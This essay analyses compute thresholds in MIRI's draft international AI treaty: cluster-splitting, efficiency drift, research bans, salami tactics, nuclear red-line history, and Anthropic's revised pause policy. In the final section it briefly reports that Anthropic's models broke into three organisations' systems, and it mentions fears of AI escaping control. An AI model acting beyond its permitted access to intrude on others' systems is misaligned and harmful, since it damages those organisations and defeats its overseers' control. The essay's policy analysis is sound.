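In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks that extra computation at the time of use could break the whole approach of training thresholds, but he also notes that the gains level off. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to make good use of most of it. Getting past such a plateau takes substantial work by scientists and engineers.

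Under a treaty that restricts research, that work might be illegal, though the draft is unclear. The commentary by Scher and colleagues says the ban must cover advances in the algorithms used to run models, but the article lists training methods and chips and does not mention methods for running them.

Existing law has the same gap. Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on how much computation a model does in use. In an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari writes that all three rely on developers to report their own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

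Ord points out that counting use as well as training would make the threshold depend partly on how people use a model. The same model might be lawful for one customer and unlawful for another, and its developer could not know in advance. Ord considers adding a second, lower training threshold to catch some of the systems that the main one misses.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI, and judged that fifteen rest on technology that large commercial providers already run, but that none is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. These are mostly one person's ratings (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the finding about states is hard to dismiss, and a global authority would worry about states most.

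### Five clusters below the limit

A developer can also stay within a limit by splitting one activity into parts that each fall below it. Under MIRI's draft, anyone may own up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering and use up to 10^22 FLOP in a training run without asking permission. Whether splitting works depends on how these two limits interact.

Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in AI training, though real training rarely reaches that full rate. At 40 percent of it, the cluster performs about 2 × 10^23 operations a year and passes the monitoring line of 10^22 in about 18 days, with no inspector on site. Five such clusters could together reach 10^24 in a year.

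MIRI's figure of about a week is lower because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, running at 50 percent of its maximum speed. On those assumptions, two clusters could reach 10^24 in a year. Switching to the faster format doesn't reduce the count. Scher and colleagues foresaw this substitution, so their draft counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

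The draft treats chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owners have networked them to perform workloads together. Five groups of sixteen H100-equivalents that train one model would therefore count as a single cluster of 80, which the owner must register and open to inspectors. The draft also forbids rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and forbids states to break up large clusters during the first 120 days to keep them off the register. It also restricts research into training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

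The draft's broader wording about performing workloads together covers the plan. The bandwidth figure alone would not be enough, since someone might manage with slower links. To apply the broader wording, an inspector has to find out what the chips were doing, so this part of the draft works more like a standard than a threshold.

The law is fairly tight, but enforcing it still depends on finding the clusters. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to track sales of loose chips. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to 8. A single cluster would then need about 37 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, and reaching 10^24 in a year would take ten clusters. Evaders would need more sites, more purchases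 and more people who might talk, but each site would be smaller and harder to spot.

A developer might also split its training over time. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP on the same model add up to almost 10^24, but none of them needs approval on its own. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, whereas MIRI's draft limits the size of a run and does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. A real treaty would have to specify this.

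### A fixed number permits more each year

A fixed compute limit loosens as training methods and data improve, even if nobody splits up work or looks for another way around the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what once took C × e^t. After two years, a run at the limit can achieve what used to take 9 times as much compute if the yearly factor is 3, 36 times as much if it is 6, and 256 times as much if it is 16.

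| Yearly improvement | What a run of 10^24 FLOP matches after two years | Time until a run of 10^22 FLOP matches one of 10^24 today | Time until one H100 can do what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years | 1 year |

The third column may be the most worrying for MIRI. The draft sets the threshold for banning a training run 100 times higher than the threshold for monitoring one. Once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, anyone can lawfully train, without being monitored, a model that would have been illegal to train at the start.

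The authority could lower its thresholds to keep pace, but not for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, holding capability constant for two years would mean lowering the ban threshold from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21, which is below the present monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues say that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

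The choice of rate matters a great deal, and estimates vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also citing a 2024 study, gives a range of 2 to 6. In its post on the thresholds, MIRI says that newer data suggest a much faster trend, and members of its team have since suggested about 16. The estimate of 16 should carry less weight than the others until more people have checked it.

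One reason for the disagreement is that the raw data are sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match the estimated capability of older ones with less training compute, and for gains in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Those gains range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4. Short gaps between models can produce absurd annual rates. If two equally capable models come out a month apart and the newer one took a fifth of the compute, the same improvement every month for a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

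There is also evidence that progress is slower for small models. The 2024 work behind the lower estimates implies a gain of about 22,000 times over a decade, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, from experiments and calculations, that the gain at 10^16 FLOP over the same decade may have been only 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give for hardware. If the gain depends on scale, a low threshold becomes outdated more slowly than a high one. But 10^16 FLOP is a millionth of even MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22, so this result is at best weak evidence about progress at that scale.

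The same paper finds that most of the gains came in two jumps. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 percent of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to what an authority would face. The compute needed for a given capability might barely fall for several years, and then one idea could make the authority's limit several times too high.

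### Restricting research as well

To counter drift, MIRI's draft would ban research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much more efficient to train. Its list of approved techniques would also keep newly discovered methods out of runs above the monitoring line. If the ban works, the yearly factors in the table no longer apply, and the 10^24 limit might last a long time.

The ban would start late, however. The drafters based their numbers on the algorithms of mid-2025, and MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after its post. By October 2026, a run of 10^24 FLOP would already match an August 2025 run of 3.6 × 10^24 at the slowest of the three rates, and one of about 2.5 × 10^25 at the fastest. DeepSeek-V3, which the ban was meant to cover, took 3 × 10^24.

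The ban would then have to hold very well for decades, which is how long Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last. If secret work and lucky discoveries still improved efficiency by only 20 percent a year, the gain would be sixfold after ten years and 38-fold after twenty. The threshold would still need revising, even though the ban had prevented most of the efficiency growth.

Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, compared with some 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. They propose interviews, resident auditors and rewards for changing fields, and their model is the secrecy that American law has imposed on nuclear weapons research since 1946. They admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI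 unnoticed. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to an estimate they cite, so a single leak could use up two years' worth of margin at the slowest rate.

AI systems that can do AI research could weaken the ban further. MIRI notes that the restrictions would be harder to verify if such models were widely available. A few researchers running old models on a licensed cluster might then do work that used to take a large laboratory, and the treaty would let them keep the models.

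The authority could test models to find out how much drift remains. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes adjusting a compute limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. MIRI's draft has a similar provision for models trained under supervision. This is better than guessing a yearly rate, but under a research ban it would likely miss gains from forbidden methods, because someone who had found such a method would be unlikely to use it in a run that inspectors were watching.

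### How MIRI chose its numbers

Nobody derived the 10^24 threshold from a calculation of how much compute is dangerous. MIRI says nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research by itself.

Scaling laws, the best-known forecasting method, can't supply the answer. They predict how a model's average error in predicting text falls as training compute grows. That error means little until someone links it to the ability to do dangerous things in the world. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks useful predictions might become possible if a research ban had already frozen them.

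So MIRI based its argument on existing models. It believes that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but may be close. Companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there is anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. MIRI therefore wanted a threshold far below the frontier. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

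MIRI did not set the line even lower because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that is safe, and because it did not want hobbyists to break the law by accident. Monitoring would be easier with a higher limit, since 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. A training run at 10^24 FLOP costs only around a million dollars, so the ban covers many organisations that could never afford to train a frontier model.

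The fog argument supports a low threshold, but not a specific one. Someone who took it literally would stop training altogether, and someone slightly less worried could use it to defend 10^25. MIRI has a range, bounded above by models that seem harmless so far and below by ordinary computing, and its choice of 10^24 within that range is a judgement.

MIRI calls the result a gamble, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. The second is that later illicit research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody monitors smaller runs.

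A commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on one H100. No inspectorate could police that, and the commenter concludes that a safety plan should not depend on policing it. The post offers no way to rule this possibility out. But the objection applies to every limit on training compute, and if it is correct, other proposals for controlling AI development face much the same problem.

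### A first filter or a ban

Critics of compute thresholds say that compute is too poor a proxy for this purpose. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research arm. The paper argues that compute is only weakly linked to capability, and capability only weakly linked to risk, so a threshold in FLOP rests on two weak links. Better data, later refinement and new designs all raise capability without much more training compute. Risk also depends on where people use a model and what safeguards it has. The paper warns that developers may game the threshold instead of dealing with the risk.

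Its best examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and Llama-3 8B learned from more of it. Even so, a standard approximation puts Falcon at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama-3 8B at about 7 × 10^23. A ban on models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would therefore have allowed Llama-3 8B but forbidden Falcon, the weaker model.

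But the Llama model came out seven months later, so the comparison partly shows drift and does not show that compute is irrelevant among models of the same date. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. The criticism of the second link also matters less here than it would for a risk like racial bias, because if the fear is a system clever enough to escape control, capability is most of the risk.

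The usual defence is more modest, and treats compute thresholds as a first filter. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, describes a two-stage system in which regulators test every model above a compute threshold and impose restrictions only on the basis of the tests. Without the first stage, they would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that could not possibly be dangerous, and start-ups would suffer most. Other filters, such as the number of users, follow capability less closely, and regulators often can't measure them until a model is in use. *Training Compute Thresholds* likewise describes such thresholds as one tool among many, which capability tests would supplement.

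This is persuasive as a defence of registration or testing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company wrongly caught by a registration threshold does some unnecessary paperwork. But it says that rules restricting what people may do with a model need careful cost-benefit analysis and adaptable criteria. Transformer goes further and calls it "foolish" to let compute alone decide whether a developer may release a model.

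A ban at 10^24 does make compute the only criterion, and it applies before there is a model to release. With a filter, a harmless model above the threshold is tested and passes, but under a ban it is never trained, so nobody finds out that it would have been harmless. The argument for using compute as a filter therefore doesn't justify a ban, which needs a separate argument.

The two uses require the threshold to move in opposite directions. A filter should catch only the few models at the frontier, so its threshold has to rise as budgets grow and more models pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Researchers cited by Ansari therefore recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. A ban's threshold has to fall, because the ban targets a fixed level of danger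 that takes less compute to reach every year.

A ban also can't easily use the other ways of drawing a line. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That works for deciding whom to audit, but a system's performance is known only after it is built, which is too late for a ban on building it. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes effective compute, which adjusts the count for better algorithms, as a promising measure. It would correct for drift if people agreed on how fast efficiency improves, but estimates range from 3 to 16 times a year. After two years, two honest inspectors could disagree by a factor of 28 about the same run.

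MIRI also argues for a ban on the grounds that the second stage of a filter may come too late. If a model could do irreversible harm as soon as it existed, testing it afterwards would not help. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests are designed to find dangers someone has already thought of. On this view, compute is a bad proxy, but it has the great advantage of being measurable in time to prevent harm, which justifies forbidding some harmless models. Whether a ban is justified then depends on how likely one thinks it is that a model somewhat above the line would be catastrophic. For someone who puts that chance near zero, Hooker's objections are decisive against a ban. For someone who accepts the 10 percent chance of extinction from future AI that Scher and colleagues use as their example, the objections are mostly reasons to lower the threshold and keep checking it.

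Under the draft, the technical body may still authorise training above 10^24 FLOP for medicine, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other work that the Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council objects. This would allow some harmless models that the compute limit would otherwise ban. But whether an applicant's training is lawful would then depend on how officials judge the project, rather than on the published number.

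## Advancing in steps too small to punish

Under MIRI's draft, officials could authorise one medical model slightly above 10^24 FLOP, then a slightly larger one, and so on, without ever making a decision that seemed important. A developer or a government could also exceed the limit by a little, wait to see whether anyone reacted, and then exceed it by a little more. The economist Thomas Schelling described this second method in *Arms and Influence* (1966), his book on how states use threats. People call it salami tactics, because the challenger takes the sausage one thin slice at a time. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their party after another.

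In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of that book, Schelling illustrates the method with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, which gets no more of him wet. Then he wades about, a little deeper each time, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. A state that advances in the same way never presents what Schelling calls "a sudden, dramatic challenge that would invoke the committed response".

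Each slice is usually a fait accompli, a change made before the other side can respond, so that the other side must either accept it or work to reverse it. Maass finds salami tactics most attractive when the other side would suffer heavily from retaliating, when it is unlikely to reverse the change, and when each fait accompli is easy to carry out. AI training fits this description well. Anyone can copy a finished model in a few hours, so a later order to delete it may achieve little, and a state that retaliates against a nuclear power risks catastrophic harm.

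### Twenty steps

Suppose a challenger can advance in 20 steps. Each step does the enforcer 1 unit of harm, and responding once would do it 5. An enforcer that weighs each step alone lets every one pass, because responding would harm it more than the step does. By the end it has suffered 20 units of harm, four times as much as one response would have caused.

This only happens to an enforcer that does not look ahead. If a single response would end the advance, an enforcer that responds at the first step gives up 5 to avoid losing 20, and responding stays worthwhile until only five steps are left. The enforcer loses all 20 only if it cannot commit itself to a limit on the total or keeps believing that the current step is probably one of the last.

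That belief need not be very optimistic. If the enforcer thinks each step has a chance q of being followed by another, it expects 1/(1 − q) steps in all, counting the current one. Responding is worthwhile only if that number is above 5, so q must be above 80 percent. An enforcer that puts q at 75 percent expects four steps and does nothing. Challengers therefore have a reason to say each time that they want nothing more, as Hitler did in September 1938 when he called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. But each step is also evidence that more will follow, so an enforcer that has watched ten of them should put q higher than 75 percent.

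Looking ahead helps less if a response stops only the current step. Suppose both sides know that there are exactly 20 steps. The enforcer wouldn't respond to the last, because 5 is more than 1. Responding to the nineteenth can't change what happens at the twentieth, so the enforcer wouldn't respond to that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Economists call this the chain-store paradox, after an example Reinhard Selten published in 1978. The reasoning fails if nobody knows which step is the last, or if the challenger suspects that the enforcer always responds. An early response may then be worthwhile because it deters the challenger from taking later steps.

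Schelling thought that a threat to punish each of many small offences can be easier to believe than a threat to punish one enormous offence, because the enforcer can punish the first offender as a lesson. He also thought that a good commitment rules out redoing the calculations. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had rechecked the calculations the night before.

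An enforcer that announces it will respond once the total harm reaches 3 still faces the same trade-off when that happens, 5 now against 1 for the next step. The limit is easier to keep if something makes that step look different from the ones before it. Schelling thought that natural breaks have this effect. Armies at war can keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would require them to agree on how much and where. A ban on all AI training would have a natural break at zero. But nothing in computer science separates 10^24 operations from 1.1 × 10^24, so a limit of 10^24 stands out only because it is round and published.

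### Approaching a line and eroding it

Someone using salami tactics crosses a line slightly and, if nothing happens, treats the new position as the limit. If the police ignore everyone who drives at 110 where the limit is 100, drivers soon behave as if the limit were 110. Critics say that bright lines invite these tactics. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, a study of how governments tried to limit Iran's nuclear programme, warns that a target that has been given an explicit red line can "snuggle up" to it. Nvidia did this when it designed the H20 to score just over 1 percent below the American export limit. But a company that does this stops at the line, so it doesn't erode the limit.

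An exact number makes a limit easier to approach but harder to erode. Suppose the law forbids "unreasonably large" training runs, and each new run is 10 percent larger than the last one the authority tolerated. Every run closely resembles one that was lawful, so no single run is clearly a breach, yet the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as large as the run that started the series. If the law instead sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, the inspector compares every run with the same number. Even the inspector in the earlier example, whose poor instruments meant that an accusation required a reading of 1.4 times the limit, would probably have a case by the fourth or fifth run.

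*Credible Commitments* gives a Cold War example of a vaguer threshold, in which the West has threatened to respond to an invasion of West Berlin. After some border clashes, the Soviet Union moves up a division to keep things calm. Next it closes the road to the city, calling this an exercise of sovereignty. When West Berlin runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them. At each stage, officials in Washington have to decide whether this is the invasion, and the city is lost before they reach an answer.

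The Western powers reduced this danger by keeping troops in West Berlin. The garrison was far too small to hold the city, but the Soviet army could not have taken it without fighting American soldiers, which would have made an American response very likely. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. In a slide presentation published by NSI (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman calls clear declaratory policy "no panacea" against faits accomplis and says that tripwires are often the best way to deter them. He adds that deploying one can provoke the other side.

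Resident inspectors could serve as a tripwire for an AI authority. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in a registered data centre would have to deceive them, which is hard to do for months, or expel them, which would clearly be a large step. Other powers would still have to act. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

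Some statistical evidence suggests that challengers prefer vague lines. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized land from another as a fait accompli. Two-thirds were in grey areas, meaning places where the border was ambiguous or islands lying awkwardly between two countries. Altman concludes that grey areas make such seizures more likely, because the attacker has a better chance of keeping the land without a war.

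The two-thirds figure is limited evidence here. Governments may leave a border vague partly because they care little about the land, in which case an attacker would have met little resistance even if the border had been precise. True salami slicing, in which one state repeatedly takes land from the same neighbour in peacetime, also seems to be rare, with only a few cases since 1918, including Germany in the 1930s and the rival claimants in the Spratly Islands. The figure therefore mostly describes single seizures, and seizing islands is very different from exceeding limits on data centres. Still, it is evidence against the idea that vagueness alone makes challengers cautious.

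### Four weaknesses

In Altman's theory, red lines are especially vulnerable to faits accomplis if they have any of four weaknesses. A line may be arbitrary, with no natural break to mark it. It may be imprecise, so that people can dispute what counts as crossing it, or unverifiable, so that nobody can tell whether someone has. It may also be incomplete, leaving open another route to the same result. The history of nuclear nonproliferation has examples of all four.

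Israel promised in the 1960s not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks about the sale of American fighter aircraft, the two governments found that they disagreed about what the word meant. The Americans thought that having a weapon counted as introducing it. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. Israel got the aircraft, and it has never announced that it has a nuclear weapon.

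India had promised Canada that it would use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. Lebovic notes that the world reacted more mildly than it did to India's openly military test in 1998.

American efforts to stop Pakistan from building a nuclear bomb in the mid-1970s concentrated on a plant for extracting plutonium, which France had agreed to supply. France pulled out in 1978, but Pakistan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium, which is another way to get bomb material. In 1984 President Reagan set an exact limit, warning Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich above 5 percent. Pakistan passed that limit within a few years. American intelligence knew, but aid continued until 1990, largely because Washington had needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army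 in Afghanistan and had been unwilling to risk losing it.

The last stage of a weapons programme is the hardest to observe. According to *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) by JINSA, an American advocacy institute that favours a hard line on Iran, American and Israeli officials disclosed in June 2024 that Iran was modelling nuclear weapons on computers, and the United States reportedly sent Iran a private warning. Computer modelling needs no large building that a satellite could photograph, so enforcing a red line there would depend on spies.

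A limit of 10^24 FLOP is precise but arbitrary and incomplete, and inspectors could not verify it well outside registered sites. Limits based on what a model can do have other weaknesses. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's policy that it would stop if its systems became too good at improving AI. According to the post, the policy never defines which safeguards would be good enough to continue, and OpenAI would judge this danger by itself, although it uses outside testers for biology and hacking.

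The post instead proposes that developers halt at an exact line, when AI systems can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by the research organisation METR. The post admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary, but measurement may be the greater problem. Two months is more than 300 working hours, and METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

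### Clear demands and vague consequences

On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. The demand was clear, but he didn't specify what the United States would do if it was ignored. The warning also came too late, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had approved the deployment that spring. When American aircraft photographed the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers that perhaps he should have said he didn't care. But he had said the opposite, and he thought doing nothing now would increase the risks.

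Drawing a red line has a real drawback. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore the line, and the government that drew it then has to act or visibly back down. They still don't think governments should give up red lines.

By one count, Washington and Moscow together drew eleven red lines over Cuba, often combining a clear demand with a vague consequence. In his televised speech on 22 October, Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, but he did not say whether he would bomb or invade if the missiles stayed. He did specify that the United States would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba against a country in the Americas.

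Kennedy's September statement also drew a line at organised Soviet combat forces in Cuba, and that line failed without anyone in Washington noticing. About 41,000 Soviet troops were there during the crisis, several times as many as American intelligence believed. Most of them left later, but not because of the threat.

Kennedy also let one breach pass, and it did him surprisingly little harm. His advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane, the air force would bomb the launch site. On 27 October a missile shot one down and killed its pilot, but Kennedy did not order the strike. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the Americans would return fire next time, and privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the next morning. A violator has the most reason to fear retaliation just after the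 violation, so an enforcer that acts quickly can trade restraint for a concession.

It would be rash to base a policy on one crisis, especially one in which both leaders were terrified of nuclear war and the Americans gave something up. Data on economic sanctions weakly support the same conclusion about demands. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev recorded threats of sanctions from 1971 to 2000. In 74 percent of cases the threatening state was specific about what it wanted, and these threats succeeded more often than the others. That may be because governments make specific demands mainly when they already expect to get their way. Only 47 percent of threats were specific about the consequences, but this figure measures how often governments specify consequences, not whether doing so works.

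Combining clear demands with unspecified penalties still makes sense. A government can't comply unless it knows what the enforcer wants. But if it also knows the exact penalty, it can decide whether a breach is worth that penalty, and the enforcer may be committed to a response that no longer suits the situation. MIRI's draft takes the same approach, with four published numbers and no fixed scale of penalties.

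### Iran at 60 percent

Uranium for power stations is usually enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and uranium for bombs to about 90 percent. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb, or roughly 240 kilograms at 20 percent. Iran had produced about 400 kilograms by late 2013, but it converted much of it into a solid form used for reactor fuel and kept its stock of gas below 200 kilograms. It also kept installing centrifuges, which Netanyahu's limit did not cover. Lebovic observes that more centrifuges were at least as dangerous, since they could eventually supply a large arsenal.

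Hymans and Gratias describe President Obama's red line as no Iranian nuclear weapon, whereas Netanyahu's was no Iranian capability to make one. According to Lebovic, the lines differed partly because Israel's bombs and aircraft were less able than those of the United States to destroy deeply buried sites, so Israel would have had to act earlier. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, thought that Iran had so far carefully expanded its capabilities while avoiding a full conflict.

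The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and the next year Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in announced steps. Brewer and Nephew, in *The new red line on Iran will fail*, report that the Trump administration then drew its own line, which was that Iran must not shorten the one year it would need to produce enough material for a bomb. By December 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent and could probably have produced that material in a month, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021). Brewer and Miller thought that a weapon Iran could put on a missile would take another year or two. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly shifting the lines damages the credibility of the governments that draw them.

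Uranium enriched to 60 percent is closer to 90 percent than it looks, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when the uranium is mostly the wrong isotope. At 3.67 percent, a producer has already done about 60 percent of the work needed to reach 90. At 20 percent it has done about nine-tenths, and at 60 percent nearly all of it. Anyone concerned about how quickly Iran could build a bomb would have needed a line well below 90 percent.

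By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel attacked first, on 13 June, although Lebovic had judged in 2016 that Israel had in effect conceded that any attack would follow the American timetable. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan.

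So staying below weapons grade did not protect Iran, though it may have bought time, since Iran had enriched to 60 percent for four years before the attack. The case is less clear than it looks, because neither Israel nor the United States had promised to tolerate 60 percent, and by May 2025 American negotiators were demanding that Iran stop enriching altogether. Iran had also gone far beyond the limits of the 2015 deal, although it could reply that the Americans had left first. The deciding factor was how Iran's enemies read its intentions. Lebovic makes the same point with Japan and South Korea, whose nuclear industries were more advanced than Iran's but alarmed hardly anyone.

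Schelling wrote that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only with an assurance not to shoot if they stop. A state that expects to be attacked even below the line has less reason to stay there and more reason to hide its work or speed it up. After the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who reported in November 2025 that they still could not verify what had become of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General could lower the FLOP limits at short notice, and any member state with credible evidence could take Protective Actions on its own. A government that kept its largest training run at 99 percent of the published limit would want to know whether doing so protected it from attack.

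### Who moves first

The enforcer in the 20-step game had no fixed law and reacted to whatever the challenger had already done. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a related problem in financial regulation. A regulator wants banks to take a precaution, such as holding more capital, but only the banks know how much it would cost them. Under a standard, a bank that turns out to have done too little must pay extra to adjust.

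In the case of AI, the precaution might be to make a data centre secure against thieves. In this example, with invented numbers, the security is worth 75 to the world. There is a 90 percent chance that it costs the only large developer 10 and a 10 percent chance that it costs 100, for an average of 19. Adding it after the building is finished costs 70 more. The authority wants the best overall result, counting the developer's costs.

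A rule that requires security from the start is worth 75 − 19 = 56 on average. Under a standard, the developer can build without security and wait. Requiring security at that point would be worth only 56 − 70 = −14, so an authority that weighs costs and benefits lets the building stand. The developer knows this in advance and builds without security, even though it could probably have afforded it easily, so the world gets none of the benefit. In the paper's words, strict standards "may suffer a credibility crisis". If the authority publishes a rule, it moves first again, and a developer gains nothing by building quickly.

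The standard does better when changes are cheaper. If changing the building costs 20 instead of 70, the authority can credibly demand security from a developer that left it out, because 56 − 20 is positive. The developer therefore builds securely, and the authority can be lenient afterwards. A developer with low costs keeps the security, because removing it would cost more than it saves, and one with high costs removes it. The standard is then worth 56.5 on average, slightly more than the rule.

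Standards also have an advantage when there are many small subjects, because no single one can influence the outcome. The regulator can observe what they all do, infer how much the precaution costs, and set the requirement accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, with costs and benefits on the same scale as above, the best rule has a value of 0 and the standard has a value of 7.6. With a single subject, the regulator learns nothing from the first move, because in this simple version of the model developers with low and high costs would make the same move.

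Kaplow's comparison of drafting costs favoured a standard at the frontier. Kotowski and colleagues give a reason to prefer a rule there, at least where changes are expensive once the developer has acted. A few developers are large enough to act strategically, and one might have spent a billion dollars on a training run by the time officials judged it unreasonable. This argument applies mainly when the evidence is mixed, which is the situation a standard is supposed to handle. Officials would then be tempted to let the developer keep the model. If they were sure the model could kill everyone, keeping it would make no sense, however much money had been spent.

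The rule's advantage also depends on the developer expecting enforcement, because otherwise the rule doesn't give the regulator the first move. The paper assumes in a footnote that the regulator will enforce a rule it has announced even when it would rather not, because failing to do so may harm it in other ways. Reagan's 5 percent line shows how easily this assumption can fail.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

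In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that when one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics read it as a retreat under commercial pressure, made when keeping the promise might have started to require sacrifices.

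Both readings are consistent with the game. Anthropic would have borne all the losses from a pause and received only a small part of the benefit, and its competitors could have cancelled much of that benefit by continuing. But this was equally true in 2023, so if the promise depended on what others did, Anthropic could have said so from the start.

The new policy faced a test within six months. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of "defecting" by not announcing even a short, symbolic pause. According to the post, the current policy commits Anthropic to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it has. On 31 August Anthropic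 wrote that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps answer part of the complaint, but they were narrower than a pause in training.

A global authority would remove the reason Anthropic gave, because its limits would bind all the competitors at once, but the temptation to loosen the limits would remain. The United States and China would lose the most from a halt, and under MIRI's draft they could agree in the Council to raise the limits, or leave on twelve months' notice. If the limits were published numbers, they would at least have to do this openly, as Anthropic had to. If Anthropic had promised only to act responsibly, it could have stopped planning for a pause without changing a word of its policy.

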